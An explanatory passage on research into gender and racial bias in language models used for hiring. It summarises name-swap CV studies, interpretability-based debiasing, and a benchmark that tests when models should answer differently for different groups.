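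In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado had 22 models choose between a man's and a woman's CV for 70 professions, then again with the names swapped. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. A forced choice reveals slight preferences because the model cannot choose to interview both candidates, so this figure is not comparable with a gap in interview rates.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details to prompts could reveal a bias that simple prompts had not. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Instructions not to discriminate had worked with simple prompts but were unreliable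 with realistic ones. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender usually reduced the gap to less than one percentage point.

The studies differ on which racial group benefits, and they used different models, résumés and prompts. A gap of zero on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the gap on another, and the same is true of a small gap on one dataset. To learn how its system behaves, an employer would have to test it with its own instructions and job descriptions.

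### When the answer should differ

People also ask language models questions whose correct answers differ between groups. US law requires men but not women to register for a possible military draft, so a model that gives both the same answer misinforms one of them. Wang, Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that most fairness tests wrongly reward identical answers to such questions because they treat any difference between groups as bias.

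They built eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in total, in which some questions call for treating groups differently and others do not. Some have factual answers, such as questions about laws that distinguish between groups. Others need a value judgement, such as whether an insult does more harm when it repeats a stereotype about the group it targets.

Two measures summarise the answers. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for different treatment on which the model correctly gives it. Contextual awareness is the share of the model's answers treating groups differently that are correct to do so. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that call for different treatment and 100 that do not, and it treats groups differently on 60 of the first set and 20 of the second. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 60 ÷ 80 = 75%. A model that always treats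 groups alike would have a demographic parity gap of zero and a difference awareness of zero.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that models that did well on existing fairness tests did not always do well on theirs. Common attempts to reduce bias, such as telling a model to avoid it, could make the results worse. A model can apparently learn to ignore groups altogether, which is appropriate for most hiring decisions but not for a question about the military draft.

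The factual questions support the argument best because anyone can check the answers. The value judgements are harder to defend as a test because people who disagree about what a group is owed will also disagree about which answers are correct. Neither point is an objection to name-swap tests of résumé screening, where a different name should almost never change the decision.
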